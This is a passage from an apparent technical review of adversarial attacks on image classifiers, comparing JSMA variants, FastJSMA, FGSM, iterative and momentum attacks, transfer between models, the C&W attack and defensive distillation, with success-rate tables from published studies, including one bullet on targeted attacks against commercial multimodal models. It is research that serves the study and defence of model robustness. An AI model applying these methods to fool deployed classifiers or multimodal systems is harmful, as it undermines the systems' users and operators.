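|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | JSMA | 87.34% | 44.63 |
| MNIST | Weighted | 96.98% | 38.10 |
| MNIST | Taylor | 98.68% | 35.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | JSMA | 84.91% | 46.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | Weighted | 94.99% | 38.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | Taylor | 96.96% | 37.45 |
| GTSRB | Non-targeted JSMA | 91.35% | 20.66 |
| GTSRB | Non-targeted Weighted | 95.31% | 17.63 |
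| GTSRB | Non-targeted Taylor | 96.87% | 15.86 |
| GTSRB | Maximal | 98.44% | 18.99 |
| GTSRB | Maximal Weighted | 99.37% | 15.52 |

The new attacks succeeded more often and changed fewer values on average. These averages may understate the improvement because they exclude failed attacks. An image on which only the Taylor version succeeded probably required many changes, which would raise the Taylor average without affecting the JSMA average.

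Maximal JSMA succeeded more often but was slower, taking 7,470 seconds on the traffic signs, compared with 3,604 for non-targeted JSMA and 660 for non-targeted Taylor JSMA. Weighted and Taylor JSMA save time mainly by needing fewer steps. They still search all pairs, and Combey and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks do not scale to large datasets.

The 87.34% success rate on MNIST is almost ten points below the 2015 result, even though the architecture and pixel budget were nearly the same. Combey and colleagues attribute the gap to their LeNet being better, with 99.49% test accuracy. When they trained a second LeNet with 98.94% test accuracy, JSMA succeeded in 96.7% of attempts on the first 1,000 test images. But the 2015 network was as easy to attack as this second LeNet, even though its 99.41% test accuracy was close to that of the first.

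Training accuracy fits the pattern better. It was 98.93% for the 2015 network and 99.34% for the second LeNet, against 99.98% for the network that resisted the attack more. Three networks are too few to establish a cause, but they show that architecture and budget are not enough to predict JSMA's success rate.

Combey and colleagues also repeated the adversarial training test, adding 20,000 JSMA examples to the MNIST training set. JSMA's success rate fell from 87.34% to 77.94%, while the Taylor version still succeeded in 85.08% of attempts.

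### FastJSMA

*FastJSMA*, by Gao, Xu and colleagues at the 2025 ICCV computer vision conference, removed the search over pixel pairs. JSMA multiplies α by β, so the best partner for a pixel depends on that pixel's own gradients. FastJSMA adds two gradients to give each pixel a single score, so it can rank the pixels individually.

To get the two gradients, the attack compares the network's output with two artificial sets of class scores. The first set lowers the current class by 1 and can raise one chosen alternative by √N, where N is the number of classes. The second lowers the current class by 1 and raises all the others by 1. With g⁻ and g⁺ as the gradients of the loss for the two sets, the score is

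G = N · g⁻ / (average size of g⁻) + g⁺ / (average size of g⁺)

FastJSMA changes the pixels with the highest scores and ignores those below a threshold. It is an untargeted attack, but it tries several likely wrong classes as targets and stops at the first success. Gao and colleagues describe its scoring as mathematically equivalent to JSMA's, but a sum and a product can rank pixels differently, so the scoring is better described as an approximation.

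They tested it on ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, and allowed changes to 8 pixels on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 196 on ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The rates are shares of all tested images, and the times are averages per image.

| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random pixels | 7.55% | 0.003 |
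| CIFAR-10 | FastJSMA | 43.98% | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | Non-targeted JSMA | 43.79% | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Weighted JSMA | 51.56% | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random pixels | 15.31% | 0.003 |
| CIFAR-100 | FastJSMA | 45.30% | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | Non-targeted JSMA | 43.87% | 61.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Weighted JSMA | 49.78% | 51.1 |
| ImageNet | Random pixels | 2.97% | 0.008 |
| ImageNet | FastJSMA | 54.89% | 7.9 |

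FastJSMA matched the original's success rate and ran about 35 times faster on CIFAR-10 and 81 times faster on CIFAR-100. Weighted JSMA succeeded more often on both datasets but took far longer. On ImageNet, neither of the older attacks fit in the graphics card's 24 gigabytes of memory. Just storing one four-byte score for every ordered pair of values in a 224 × 224 colour image would take about 91 gigabytes.

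The 54.89% success rate on ImageNet shows that a saliency attack can succeed on a dataset where JSMA's published score was 0%. The ImageNet attack also had a smaller relative budget than the CIFAR attacks. Its 196 pixels are 0.39% of a 224 × 224 image, while 8 pixels are 0.78% of a 32 × 32 image, although the paper gives 0.78% for both.

On CIFAR-10, FastJSMA matched the original only when it could try up to ten alternative classes. With one try, its success rate was 35.2%, more than eight percentage points below that of non-targeted JSMA.

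The comparison with JSMA also covers only the 8-pixel budget. FastJSMA's success on CIFAR-10 rose from 26.0% with 2 pixels to 69.5% with 50. Wiyatno and Xu tested non-targeted JSMA on a different CIFAR-10 network with no pixel limit. It succeeded on every image it attacked and changed only 18.6 colour values on average. ResNet18 may be harder to attack than that network, or FastJSMA's simpler scores may become less effective than JSMA's as the budget grows. Running both attacks on the same network with 50 pixels would help separate these explanations.

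## Larger budgets and more steps against Inception v3

JSMA's pair search was too slow for ImageNet, but FGSM and iterative attacks are practical there because each gradient covers all 268,203 values in an Inception v3 input. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with L∞ budgets from 2 to 128 on the 0–255 pixel scale. FGSM caused many of its misclassifications at the smallest budgets and gained little from larger ones. Iterative attacks usually caused more misclassifications, but that advantage can disappear when their examples are used on another model.

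### The iterative update

The basic iterative method starts from the original image, x₀ = x, and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

where gₜ is the gradient of the loss at the current image and α is the step size. Clipping moves any value that has left the budget back to its edge, and keeps every value between 0 and 255. With ε = 8, a pixel that began at 100 stays between 92 and 108, and one that began at 250 stays between 242 and 255.

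Kurakin and colleagues also introduced a targeted version, the iterative least-likely class method. It picks the class the network considers least likely for the clean image, computes the loss as if that class were the true one, and subtracts the gradient's sign instead of adding it. They wanted to cause more interesting mistakes than confusing one breed of sled dog with another. The method also never uses the true label, which avoids label leaking, a problem with networks trained on FGSM examples.

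PGD uses the same clipped update but starts from a random point within the budget (*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, 2026). Different starting points can lead to different adversarial examples, so an attacker can run PGD several times on one image and keep any example that fools the model.

### A full step that overshoots

Suppose an image has two pixels, which the attack changes by a and b, and there are two classes. The true class's logit exceeds its rival's by

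L = 3 − 3a − b + 2ab

and the label is wrong when L is negative. The loss, log(1 + e^(−L)), rises as L falls. The term 2ab makes the model curved, because brightening both pixels together partly cancels the effect of brightening each one.

At the original image, raising a lowers L at a rate of 3 and raising b lowers it at a rate of 1, so FGSM with a budget of 2 raises both by 2. L ends at 3, where it started, whereas it would fall to −5 if the model were linear.

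An iterative attack with steps of 1 first raises both pixels, a and b, by 1. At that point, raising a still lowers L, but raising b now increases L. The second step therefore raises a by 1 again and returns b to its original value.

| Image | a | b | L | Loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.05 | correct |
| After one full step | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.05 | correct |
| After the first half step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | correct |
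| After the second half step | 2 | 0 | −3 | 3.05 | wrong |

Changing the budget would not make FGSM succeed. When both pixels move by the same amount t, L equals 1 + 2(t − 1)², which never falls below 1. Yet changing only the first pixel by more than 1 flips the label.

### Accuracy at each budget

A photograph counts as correct for top-1 accuracy only if the true class scores highest, and for top-5 accuracy if the true class is among the five highest. In the 2016 experiment, FGSM halved top-1 accuracy and cut top-5 accuracy by about 40% even at the smallest budgets. Accuracy then stayed roughly level until ε = 32 and fell slowly to almost zero at 128. The basic iterative method was stronger than FGSM below about ε = 48, but it stopped improving as the budget grew.

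*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives exact top-1 accuracies for budgets up to 16. The clean accuracies differ slightly because the rows come from different training runs.

| Attack on Inception v3 | No attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
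| Basic iterative | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Making FGSM's budget eight times larger lowered accuracy by only four points, equivalent to raising the success rate on initially correct images from about 47% to 52%. The single step towards the least likely class even reduced accuracy less at ε = 16 than at ε = 8.

The last two rows show that the basic iterative method plateaued because of a weakness in the attack itself. Both methods used the same step size and number of steps, but at ε = 16 the basic method left 25.9% of the photographs correctly labelled, while the other left 0.7%. The basic method therefore missed adversarial examples within the budget for about a quarter of the photographs.

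A later experiment had no such plateau. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) ran the basic iterative method on Inception v3 at ε = 16 and succeeded on all 1,000 images, using 10 steps where Kurakin and colleagues had used 20. FGSM also did better, at 72.3%. They attacked only images that all seven of their networks classified correctly, which should if anything have made the attack harder. They also used larger steps (1.6), and their copy of the network may have had different weights, but neither paper tests what caused the gap. Evidently, even a simple attack's success rate can vary between experiments that use the same architecture and budget.

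### Why a larger budget helped so little

Every image allowed at ε = 8 is also allowed at ε = 16, so a network's true robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. But FGSM generates only one of the allowed images, and a larger budget moves that image farther from the original, so an attack that succeeded at the smaller distance can fail at the larger one.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that on ImageNet networks, the distances along a single gradient direction that produced a wrong label could form several separate ranges, with correct labels in between. They also moved an image in the opposite direction, which at first raises the true class's probability. The label still changed after a much shorter distance than in a random direction, which they attribute to the gradient changing sharply with distance.

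These results explain the plateau better than the original linear argument, which concerns small perturbations. Near the image, the gradient is accurate enough that FGSM quickly fools the network on the easier photographs. Farther away, the direction computed at the start is no longer accurate, so a larger budget gains about as many successes as it loses. Dong, Liao and colleagues tested budgets from 1 to 40 and found that FGSM's success rate against Inception v3 fell once the perturbation became large, while the iterative attacks soon reached 100%.

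Accuracy finally falls because, as Kurakin and colleagues note, FGSM at high budgets destroys the picture's content, so that people cannot recognize it either. At ε = 128, an attack can turn every photograph into the same uniform grey. Any network must give these identical images the same label, which would be correct for about one photograph in a thousand. Near-zero accuracy at this budget therefore does not distinguish one network from another, and an attack that leaves many labels correct has failed to find effective perturbations that exist.

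### The number of steps as a second budget

An iterative attack needs one gradient calculation per step, so the number of steps sets a computation budget separate from ε. Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of 1 and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. This gives 5 steps at ε = 4, 20 at ε = 16 and 132 at ε = 128. Attacking all 50,000 photographs at ε = 16 took a million gradient calculations, compared with 50,000 for FGSM.

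The rule for the number of steps was meant to let a pixel reach the edge of its permitted range without making the experiments too slow. It also makes the number of steps increase with ε along each curve. Under the least-likely class method, accuracy fell from 23.3% at ε = 2 to 0.7% at ε = 16, but ε was eight times as large and the attack took about eight times as many steps, so the curve cannot separate the two effects.

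Step size and step count also limit how often a pixel can reverse direction and still reach the edge of the budget. If α is ε divided by the number of steps, as in the experiments of Dong, Liao and colleagues, a pixel reaches the edge only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. Ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255 allow a total movement of 20/255, so a pixel can reverse direction and still reach the edge.

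Against the model that supplies the gradients, extra steps usually help until the attack stops finding better images. Their effect on a different model depends on the method:

- With the basic iterative method, Dong, Liao and colleagues found that success on other ImageNet networks gradually fell as they went from 1 step to 10.
- With a more elaborate attack in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021), going from 10 steps to 50 raised success on undefended networks by 6.9% on average. On defended networks, success rose and then fell.
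- *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports targeted attacks on six commercial models that process both images and text. Average success rose from 69.5% at 100 steps to 85.5% at 300, then fell slightly to 84.5% at 500.

*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) argues that comparisons of transfer attacks should fix the running time instead of the number of steps. An attacker has limited time, and an attack with faster steps can take more of them in that time. Some attacks reached notably higher success rates under this rule.

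### When FGSM transfers better

The ranking of attacks can reverse when adversarial examples made on one model are used against another. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* tested this with 1,000 ImageNet photographs at ε = 16. The attacks used the gradients of one Inception v3. The targets included a second Inception v3 trained from a different random initialization, and the newer Inception v4.

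The paper reports an error rate over all 1,000 altered photographs and a transfer rate over only the photographs that the source model labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.

| Attack | Error rate on source | Error rate on second v3 | Error rate on v4 | Transfer rate to second v3 | Transfer rate to v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 52% | 45% | 56% | 47% |
| Basic iterative | 78% | 51% | 42% | 46% | 33% |
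| Iterative least-likely class | 100% | 32% | 27% | 13% | 9% |

The transfer rates show a clear reversal, with FGSM ten points ahead of the basic iterative method on the second Inception v3, but in the error rates it leads by only one point. The leads differ because each transfer rate counts only the photographs on which that method fooled the source model. For FGSM, these are mainly photographs that are easy to attack, and many of them are probably easy on other models too. The iterative method also succeeds on harder photographs, which lower its transfer rate. An attacker who can discard failures before using the images would care about the transfer rate, but the error rate is the fairer comparison.

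FGSM still produced the higher error rate for all twelve pairs of different models in the experiment, by one to ten percentage points. The least-likely class method produced much lower error rates. Its 32% error rate on the second Inception v3 includes photographs that the network would have mislabelled without an attack, normally about 22% of the total.

Dong, Liao and colleagues avoided both complications by testing every attack on the same 1,000 images, all classified correctly before the attack. With Inception v3 as the source, FGSM fooled Inception v4 on 28.2% of the images and the basic iterative method on 22.8%. The ranking reversed with Inception v4 as the source and Inception v3 as the target, where the iterative method succeeded on 35.8% and FGSM on 32.7%.

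More recent results show a larger gap. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, generated adversarial examples on ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, at a budget of 16/255. FGSM caused an error rate of 49.2% on ResNet-50 itself and 32.8% on Inception v3. The basic iterative method caused error rates of 99.6% on ResNet-50 and 17.7% on Inception v3.

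### Fitting the source model too closely

The usual explanation is that iterative attacks overfit to the source model. They recompute the gradient of that model's loss at every step, so they may end in a small region that only this model mislabels. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, which other models are more likely to share. Kurakin and colleagues suggested this explanation but said they had not studied it further. For one photograph, Liu, Chen and colleagues found a small hole of this kind in the region that VGG-16, a convolutional network, labelled correctly. Four other networks had no such hole, so an adversarial example inside it would not transfer to them.

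The best evidence for overfitting comes from attacks on several models at once. Dong, Liao and colleagues attacked the averaged logits of three networks and tested the resulting adversarial examples on Inception v3, which was not one of the three. The basic iterative method succeeded on 72.1% of the images and FGSM on 45.7%. The iterative method also succeeded more often than FGSM when each of the other three networks was left out instead. This is what overfitting predicts, since exploiting a flaw peculiar to one model does little to fool an average of three.

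Momentum can also remove FGSM's advantage, so taking many steps does not in itself prevent transfer. A momentum attack adds up the gradients from earlier steps and moves according to the sign of the sum, so one odd gradient has less influence. With Inception v3 as the only source, momentum raised success on Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%, and the attack still fooled the source every time. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the best method in the same family, which looks for images whose neighbours also have a high loss, caused a 91.4% error rate on Inception v3, compared with 32.8% for FGSM.

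A rival explanation is that FGSM simply changes the image more. An iterative attack can move a pixel one way and then back, so its total change is often smaller in L2 under the same L∞ budget. Dong, Liao and colleagues acknowledge that momentum could help for this reason too, because steadier directions produce larger L2 changes.

Liu, Chen and colleagues compared attacks at nearly the same L2 size on 100 ImageNet photographs. FGSM usually transfers better than attacks with more steps, but here it transferred worse than an optimization attack with 100 steps. This supports the rival explanation, and size seems to account for part of FGSM's usual advantage. A different one-step attack, which follows the gradient itself instead of its sign, transferred about as well as the 100-step attack and sometimes better. When the attacks were made on GoogLeNet, ResNet-152 labeled 25% of the images correctly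 after this one-step attack and 39% after the 100-step attack. Fitting to one model for 100 steps therefore brought no clear benefit on others.

An experiment with printed images suggests that iterative changes are easily disrupted even when the model stays the same. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images at ε = 16, photographed the prints with a phone and gave the photographs to the same Inception v3. This restored the correct label for 12.5% of the successful FGSM examples, 40.4% of the basic iterative ones and 72.2% of the least-likely class ones. Each test began with only 102 images, and the size of the changes could also explain the result, because larger changes would be expected to survive printing better.

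### Targets that are not neural networks

The reversal also appears when the target is a very different kind of classifier. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) computed adversarial examples on VGG-16 with CIFAR-10 pictures and tried them on four older types of classifier, which receive only a summary of the edge directions in each part of the picture. PGD cut VGG-16's own accuracy to about 1% and FGSM cut it to about 18%, but FGSM did more damage to the older classifiers in all 32 comparisons. The comparisons are not fully independent, because 28 of them reuse one set of altered pictures per attack, made at a budget of 4/255.

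*Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar reversal in malware detection. The target was a random forest, which combines the votes of 200 decision trees. Using 30 measurements of each file, it correctly labelled 88.2% of 1,195 test files as harmless or malicious. The researchers trained a small neural network to imitate the forest's labels, computed the attacks on that network and tested them on the forest. The budgets ranged from 0.01 to 0.20 standard deviations of each measurement.

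The error rate peaked at 52.89% for FGSM, at a budget of 0.15, and at 45.19% for PGD, at a budget of 0.20. FGSM had the higher error rate at all eight budgets. These rates cover all test files, including the 11.8% that the forest mislabelled without an attack. Counting only the files it initially labelled correctly, the peaks would be about 47% and 38%.

The figures reported by Alevcan and colleagues do not support their conclusion that PGD overfits the imitation network. They report a transferability score, defined as the success rate on the forest divided by the success rate on the imitation network. Dividing the forest success rate by this score gives a success rate of about 66% on the imitation network for both attacks at every budget. If that is correct, PGD did not fit the imitation network any better than FGSM did. However, it is implausible that the rate would stay fixed while the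 budget grew twentyfold, so the scores may all have been calculated with the same denominator.

PGD's changes were also about 21% shorter in L2 on average, which could matter a great deal against a forest, whose output changes only when a measurement crosses one of the trees' thresholds. The shorter changes explain much of the reversal at some budgets, but not all of it. At a budget of 0.10, FGSM's success rate was 45.4% and PGD's was 36.2%. PGD's changes at that budget were as long as FGSM's would be at about 0.078, where interpolating from neighbouring budgets gives FGSM a success rate of about 40%. Comparing the attacks at equal length would therefore reduce the gap from nine points to between three and four. At a budget of 0.20, the same adjustment makes almost no difference, because FGSM's success rate had already levelled off.

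The reported p-value of 0.0017 comes from comparing the two attacks across eight budgets on a single pair of models, so it cannot show whether another imitation network would give the same ranking. The attacks also altered the 30 measurements directly and never produced a working file with the altered values. Some measurements are counts or yes-or-no flags, which cannot change by a tenth of a standard deviation in a real program.

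## Three attacks compared on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

FGSM often fails when it has to produce a particular wrong label, though its examples can transfer well to a second model. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner compared FGSM, an iterative attack, JSMA and their own new attack, now usually called C&W, on undefended networks for all three datasets. With a randomly chosen target label, FGSM succeeded on about half of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images but only 2% of the ImageNet images. The iterative attack succeeded on at least 99% in every dataset.

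The comparison used the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with small convolutional networks that had 99.5% and 80% accuracy respectively. For ImageNet, it used Inception v3 and 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly. FGSM and the iterative attack were run with a search over ε, with no upper limit, for the smallest change that produced the target label. An attempt failed only if no value of ε worked.

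The table gives success rates for random targets, with the mean change over successful attempts in brackets. L∞ changes are on the 0-to-1 brightness scale.

| Attack | Norm | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L∞ | 42% (0.26) | 51% (0.029) | 2% (0.064) |
| Iterative | L∞ | 100% (0.19) | 100% (0.014) | 99% (0.01) |
| C&W | L∞ | 100% (0.16) | 100% (0.013) | 100% (0.006) |
| JSMA, using logits | L0 | 100% (56) | 100% (58) | 0% |
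| C&W | L0 | 100% (16) | 100% (13) | 100% (410) |
| C&W | L2 | 100% (1.76) | 100% (0.33) | 100% (0.96) |

JSMA's 0% on ImageNet means only that its pair search was too slow to run there.

The gap in success rate between single-step FGSM and the iterative attack was widest for the hardest targets. FGSM reached the hardest wrong class on 0% of MNIST images and 1% of CIFAR-10 images, and the least likely class on 0% of ImageNet images. The iterative attack reached the same targets on 100%, 100% and 98% of images, respectively.

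*EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment with similar networks, using only images that the networks had classified correctly. FGSM reached randomly chosen target classes for 42.5% of images on MNIST, 52.3% on CIFAR-10 and 3% on ImageNet, so the pattern does not depend on one sample of images or one copy of the code.

### Leaving one class without reaching another

Targeted FGSM takes a single step of size ε towards the chosen class, which must end up above all the others.

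Suppose the true class has a logit of 5, a similar class has 4 and the target has 0. Each unit of movement lowers the true class's logit by 2, raises the target's by 1 and leaves the similar class's unchanged. The label switches to the similar class after half a unit, but the target's logit becomes the highest only after four units. If nonlinearity in the network stops the target's logit from rising after three units, FGSM never reaches the target at any budget. An iterative attack can recompute the gradient at that point and find a new direction that raises the target's logit.

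Liu, Chen and colleagues compared untargeted and targeted attacks on 100 photographs and five ImageNet networks. Their untargeted attack, which takes one step along the gradient itself, made the network that supplied the gradient misclassify 95% to 99% of the photographs. The targeted version produced the chosen label on 1%, while a targeted attack with 100 steps succeeded on all of them. All three attacks changed the photographs by about the same amount.

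A one-step attack searches only along a straight line, which passes through regions with few different labels. For one photograph, Liu, Chen and colleagues mapped the labels that the five networks assigned across a plane containing VGG-16's gradient direction and a random direction. Each network assigned between 9 and 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, so the plane contained no targeted adversarial example for at least 97.9% of classes. A targeted attack would follow a different line, but that line would probably cross few labels too.

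This limit matters more when there are more classes. If a line crosses four wrong labels, a randomly chosen target has a 44% chance of being among them with ten classes and a 0.4% chance with 1,000. FGSM steps toward its target, so it should beat these odds, but on ImageNet there are still far more other labels it can land on. Chen and colleagues also recorded how often FGSM could reach at least one of nine wrong classes. It succeeded on 99.9% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images, where the nine included every wrong class, and on 19% of ImageNet images, where the nine were drawn at random.

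### Success rates without a cap

Carlini and Wagner counted every success, however much the attack changed the image, so a high rate in their table does not show how often the attack would succeed within a fixed budget such as 8/255. On CIFAR-10, FGSM reached the hardest target on only 1% of images, and those needed an average change of 0.34, or about 87 brightness steps, compared with the 8 steps that a budget of 8/255 allows.

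JSMA achieved similar success rates on MNIST under different test rules. In one test, it reached the hardest target digit on 98% of images, changing 180 pixels on average. Papernot and colleagues reported a 97.10% success rate in 2015 for attempts at every wrong digit, with a limit of 112 pixels.

A larger perturbation budget would not have made FGSM effective on ImageNet, where its success rate was 2%, because the search had no cap on ε and had already tried larger values.

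The untargeted results on ImageNet look very different. Carlini and Wagner list FGSM at 100% success with a mean change of 0.004, about one brightness step. This is hard to reconcile with the fixed-budget results of Kurakin and colleagues, in which at least about 31% of images kept their correct label at every budget from 2 to 32 steps. If most of those images needed large changes, the mean would be far above one step.

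The difference may come from what counts as one attempt. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a shortcut for attacking every target and keeping the closest result. On ImageNet, they sampled 100 targets per image to estimate the easiest and hardest cases. If the 100% comes from trying 100 targets on each image, it is not a success rate for FGSM's usual single attempt.

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) show that success rate can be a poor measure of an untargeted attack when the perturbation budget is uncapped. They searched for FGSM's smallest successful budget on five CIFAR-10 networks, and the attack succeeded on 97.6% of images on average. It still ranked among the five worst L∞ attacks because its perturbations were much larger than necessary.

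The ranking compares each attack's whole curve of robust accuracy against budget with a combined curve, which uses the smallest successful change that any attack found for each image. An attack scores higher the closer its curve is to the combined one, and a score of 100% means that it matched the smallest known change on every image. On one adversarially trained network, FGSM and an iterative attack with adaptive steps both succeeded on 100% of images, but FGSM scored 62.1% and the iterative attack scored 99.0%.

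### Why the mean change can mislead

The mean perturbation sizes in the 2016 table exclude failed attempts, so an attack's mean can fall when it fails on difficult images. This happened with the softmax and logit versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST.

| Target | Softmax version: success | Softmax version: mean change | Logit version: success | Logit version: mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
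| Easiest | 80% | 4.55 | 100% | 1.94 |
| Random | 44% | 3.22 | 100% | 3.47 |
| Hardest | 18% | 2.93 | 100% | 6.03 |

The softmax version's mean change to the images fell as the targets became harder, because only the easier images remained in the average. On the hardest targets, the mean alone would make it look twice as good as the logit version. The paper labels these changes as L2 distances, but they may be squared distances, because they are close to the squares of the L2 distances in its main comparison.

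In Chen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, a one-step attack that limited the sum of all pixel changes had a mean L2 change of 0.187, compared with 0.705 for the C&W attack. But the one-step attack reached its target on only 1% of the images, while the C&W attack reached it on all of them.

A median that treats each failure as an infinitely large change avoids this problem. FGSM has no finite median for random targets on MNIST because it failed on more than half of the images. A median describes only one point on the curve, so two attacks with the same median can still differ greatly on the harder half of the images.

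Images that the network already mislabels can also lower an attack's mean change, since their easiest wrong label requires none. The CIFAR-10 network mislabelled about a fifth of its test images, and Carlini and Wagner did not remove them. Their attack's mean L2 change for the easiest target was 0.17. If a fifth of the changes were zero, the mean for the other images would be about 0.21, close to the 0.209 that Chen and colleagues found on correctly classified images.

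### How the C&W attack works

The C&W attack looks for the smallest change that produces the target label t. Gradient methods cannot use the label directly, because it stays constant and then jumps. The L2 version of the attack therefore minimizes

‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′)

where x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and f measures how far the network is from choosing the target:

f(x′) = max(Z_other − Z_t, −κ)

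Z_t is the target's logit and Z_other is the highest logit of any other class. If Z_other is 8 and Z_t is 5, f is 3. The comparison used κ = 0, so f stays at 0 once the target's logit is the highest. From then on, making the network more confident brings no benefit, and the attack only shrinks the change. With a positive κ, the attack continues until the target's logit leads by κ, which helps its examples transfer to other models.

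Carlini and Wagner tested seven versions of the objective function f. Cross-entropy, the usual choice in earlier attacks, and the logit difference both succeeded every time, but for random targets on MNIST, cross-entropy produced a larger mean change (4.35) than the logit difference (3.47).

They traced the problem to the softmax. Near the original image, the target's probability is almost zero and barely changes with the pixels. Its gradient was typically about 2⁻²⁰ there, but about 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. The attack therefore needs an enormous c to start changing the image, and as the gradient grows, the same c makes the penalty on the size of the change negligible. The logits change almost linearly between the two images, so if the loss uses them instead, one value of c can balance both terms along the whole path.

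Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. The attack enforces this with a change of variables, writing each pixel as

x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

and adjusting wᵢ instead of the pixel. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every wᵢ gives a valid pixel. A value of 0 gives 0.5, for example, and a value of 1 gives about 0.88. Clipping the pixels after each step can interfere with optimizers that carry momentum from one step to the next, such as Adam, which the attack uses. In the tests, however, the choice mattered little. With the logit difference and random targets, clipping after each step gave a mean of 3.41, slightly better than the 3.47 from the change of variables.

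If the remaining parameter, c, is too small, the attack stays close to the original image and never reaches the target, while too large a value makes it succeed but change the image more than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and became less efficient above 1. The attack therefore uses binary search to find the smallest c that works. The resulting change was within 5% of the best available one 70% of the time, and within 30% of it 98% of the time.

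The other two norms need different procedures:

- **L0:** The attack runs the L2 version, finds the pixel whose change contributes least, restores that pixel permanently and repeats until it can no longer succeed. JSMA works the other way, by adding pixels.
- **L∞:** Only the largest change affects the L∞ norm, so gradient descent tends to shrink one pixel's change while another grows. The attack instead penalizes every change above a threshold, and lowers the threshold by 10% whenever all the changes fit below it.

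Finally, the attack rounds each pixel to a whole brightness level. Its changes are so small that rounding can undo a success, and when that happens the attack adjusts individual pixels.

### How much smaller the changes were

The C&W attack's largest improvement was over JSMA. For random targets, it changed 16 pixels on MNIST, compared with 56 for JSMA, and 13 on CIFAR-10, compared with 58. On ImageNet it changed 410 pixels, less than 0.5% of the image.

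Carlini and Wagner compared their L2 attack with DeepFool, an untargeted attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary. The C&W attack's mean L2 change for the easiest target was 1.36 on MNIST, compared with 2.11 for DeepFool. The figures were 0.17 and 0.85 on CIFAR-10, and 0.32 and 0.91 on ImageNet.

The L∞ improvement over the iterative attack was much smaller and did not hold in every case. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, the C&W attack needed a mean change of 0.0092 and the iterative attack only 0.0078, although the paper states that its attacks were never worse. On ImageNet, the mean change was about 1.5 brightness steps for random targets and 2.5 for the least likely ones, so one step was not enough for many images. The paper nevertheless states that changing the lowest bit of each pixel, which is one step, can give an ImageNet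 image any desired label.

The C&W attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L∞ attacks, so extra computation could explain some of its advantage. Chen and colleagues gave the L2 iterative attack 10,000 gradient calculations per image and C&W 9,000. Both attacks always succeeded with randomly chosen target classes, but the iterative attack's mean L2 change was 22% larger on MNIST, 25% larger on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as large on ImageNet.

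Trying 1,000 budgets with only ten steps at each may have been a poor use of the iterative attack's calculations. Cinà and colleagues instead used ten budgets with about 100 steps at each. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the basic iterative method then scored 97.4% for L2 changes, slightly above the best C&W result of 96.0%. The researchers had cut the C&W attack's usual number of steps to fit the same limit on computation.

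The result also depended on the implementation. The versions of the L2 C&W attack in five software libraries all succeeded on at least 99.5% of the images, but their scores ranged from 65.3% to 96.0%.

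## Defensive distillation and the attacks it stopped

Carlini and Wagner built their attack (C&W) to test defensive distillation, a training method that had cut JSMA's success rate on MNIST from 95.89% to 0.45%. JSMA failed largely because distillation makes a network so confident that the computer rounds its gradient to exactly zero. The C&W attack succeeded every time against distilled networks.

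### Training at a high temperature

Distillation trains one network to reproduce another's output probabilities, usually so that a small network can replace a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defence by giving both networks the same architecture. The method depends on a temperature, T, which divides the logits before the softmax:

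p_i = e^(Z_i/T) ÷ the sum of e^(Z_j/T) over all classes j

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Higher temperatures even out the probabilities. Logits of 8, 4 and 0 give 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03% at T = 1, but 47%, 32% and 21% at T = 10.

Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, at a high temperature.
2. Run the teacher on every training image at that temperature and keep its probabilities as "soft labels".
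3. Train a second network on the soft labels, again at that temperature.
4. Set T back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

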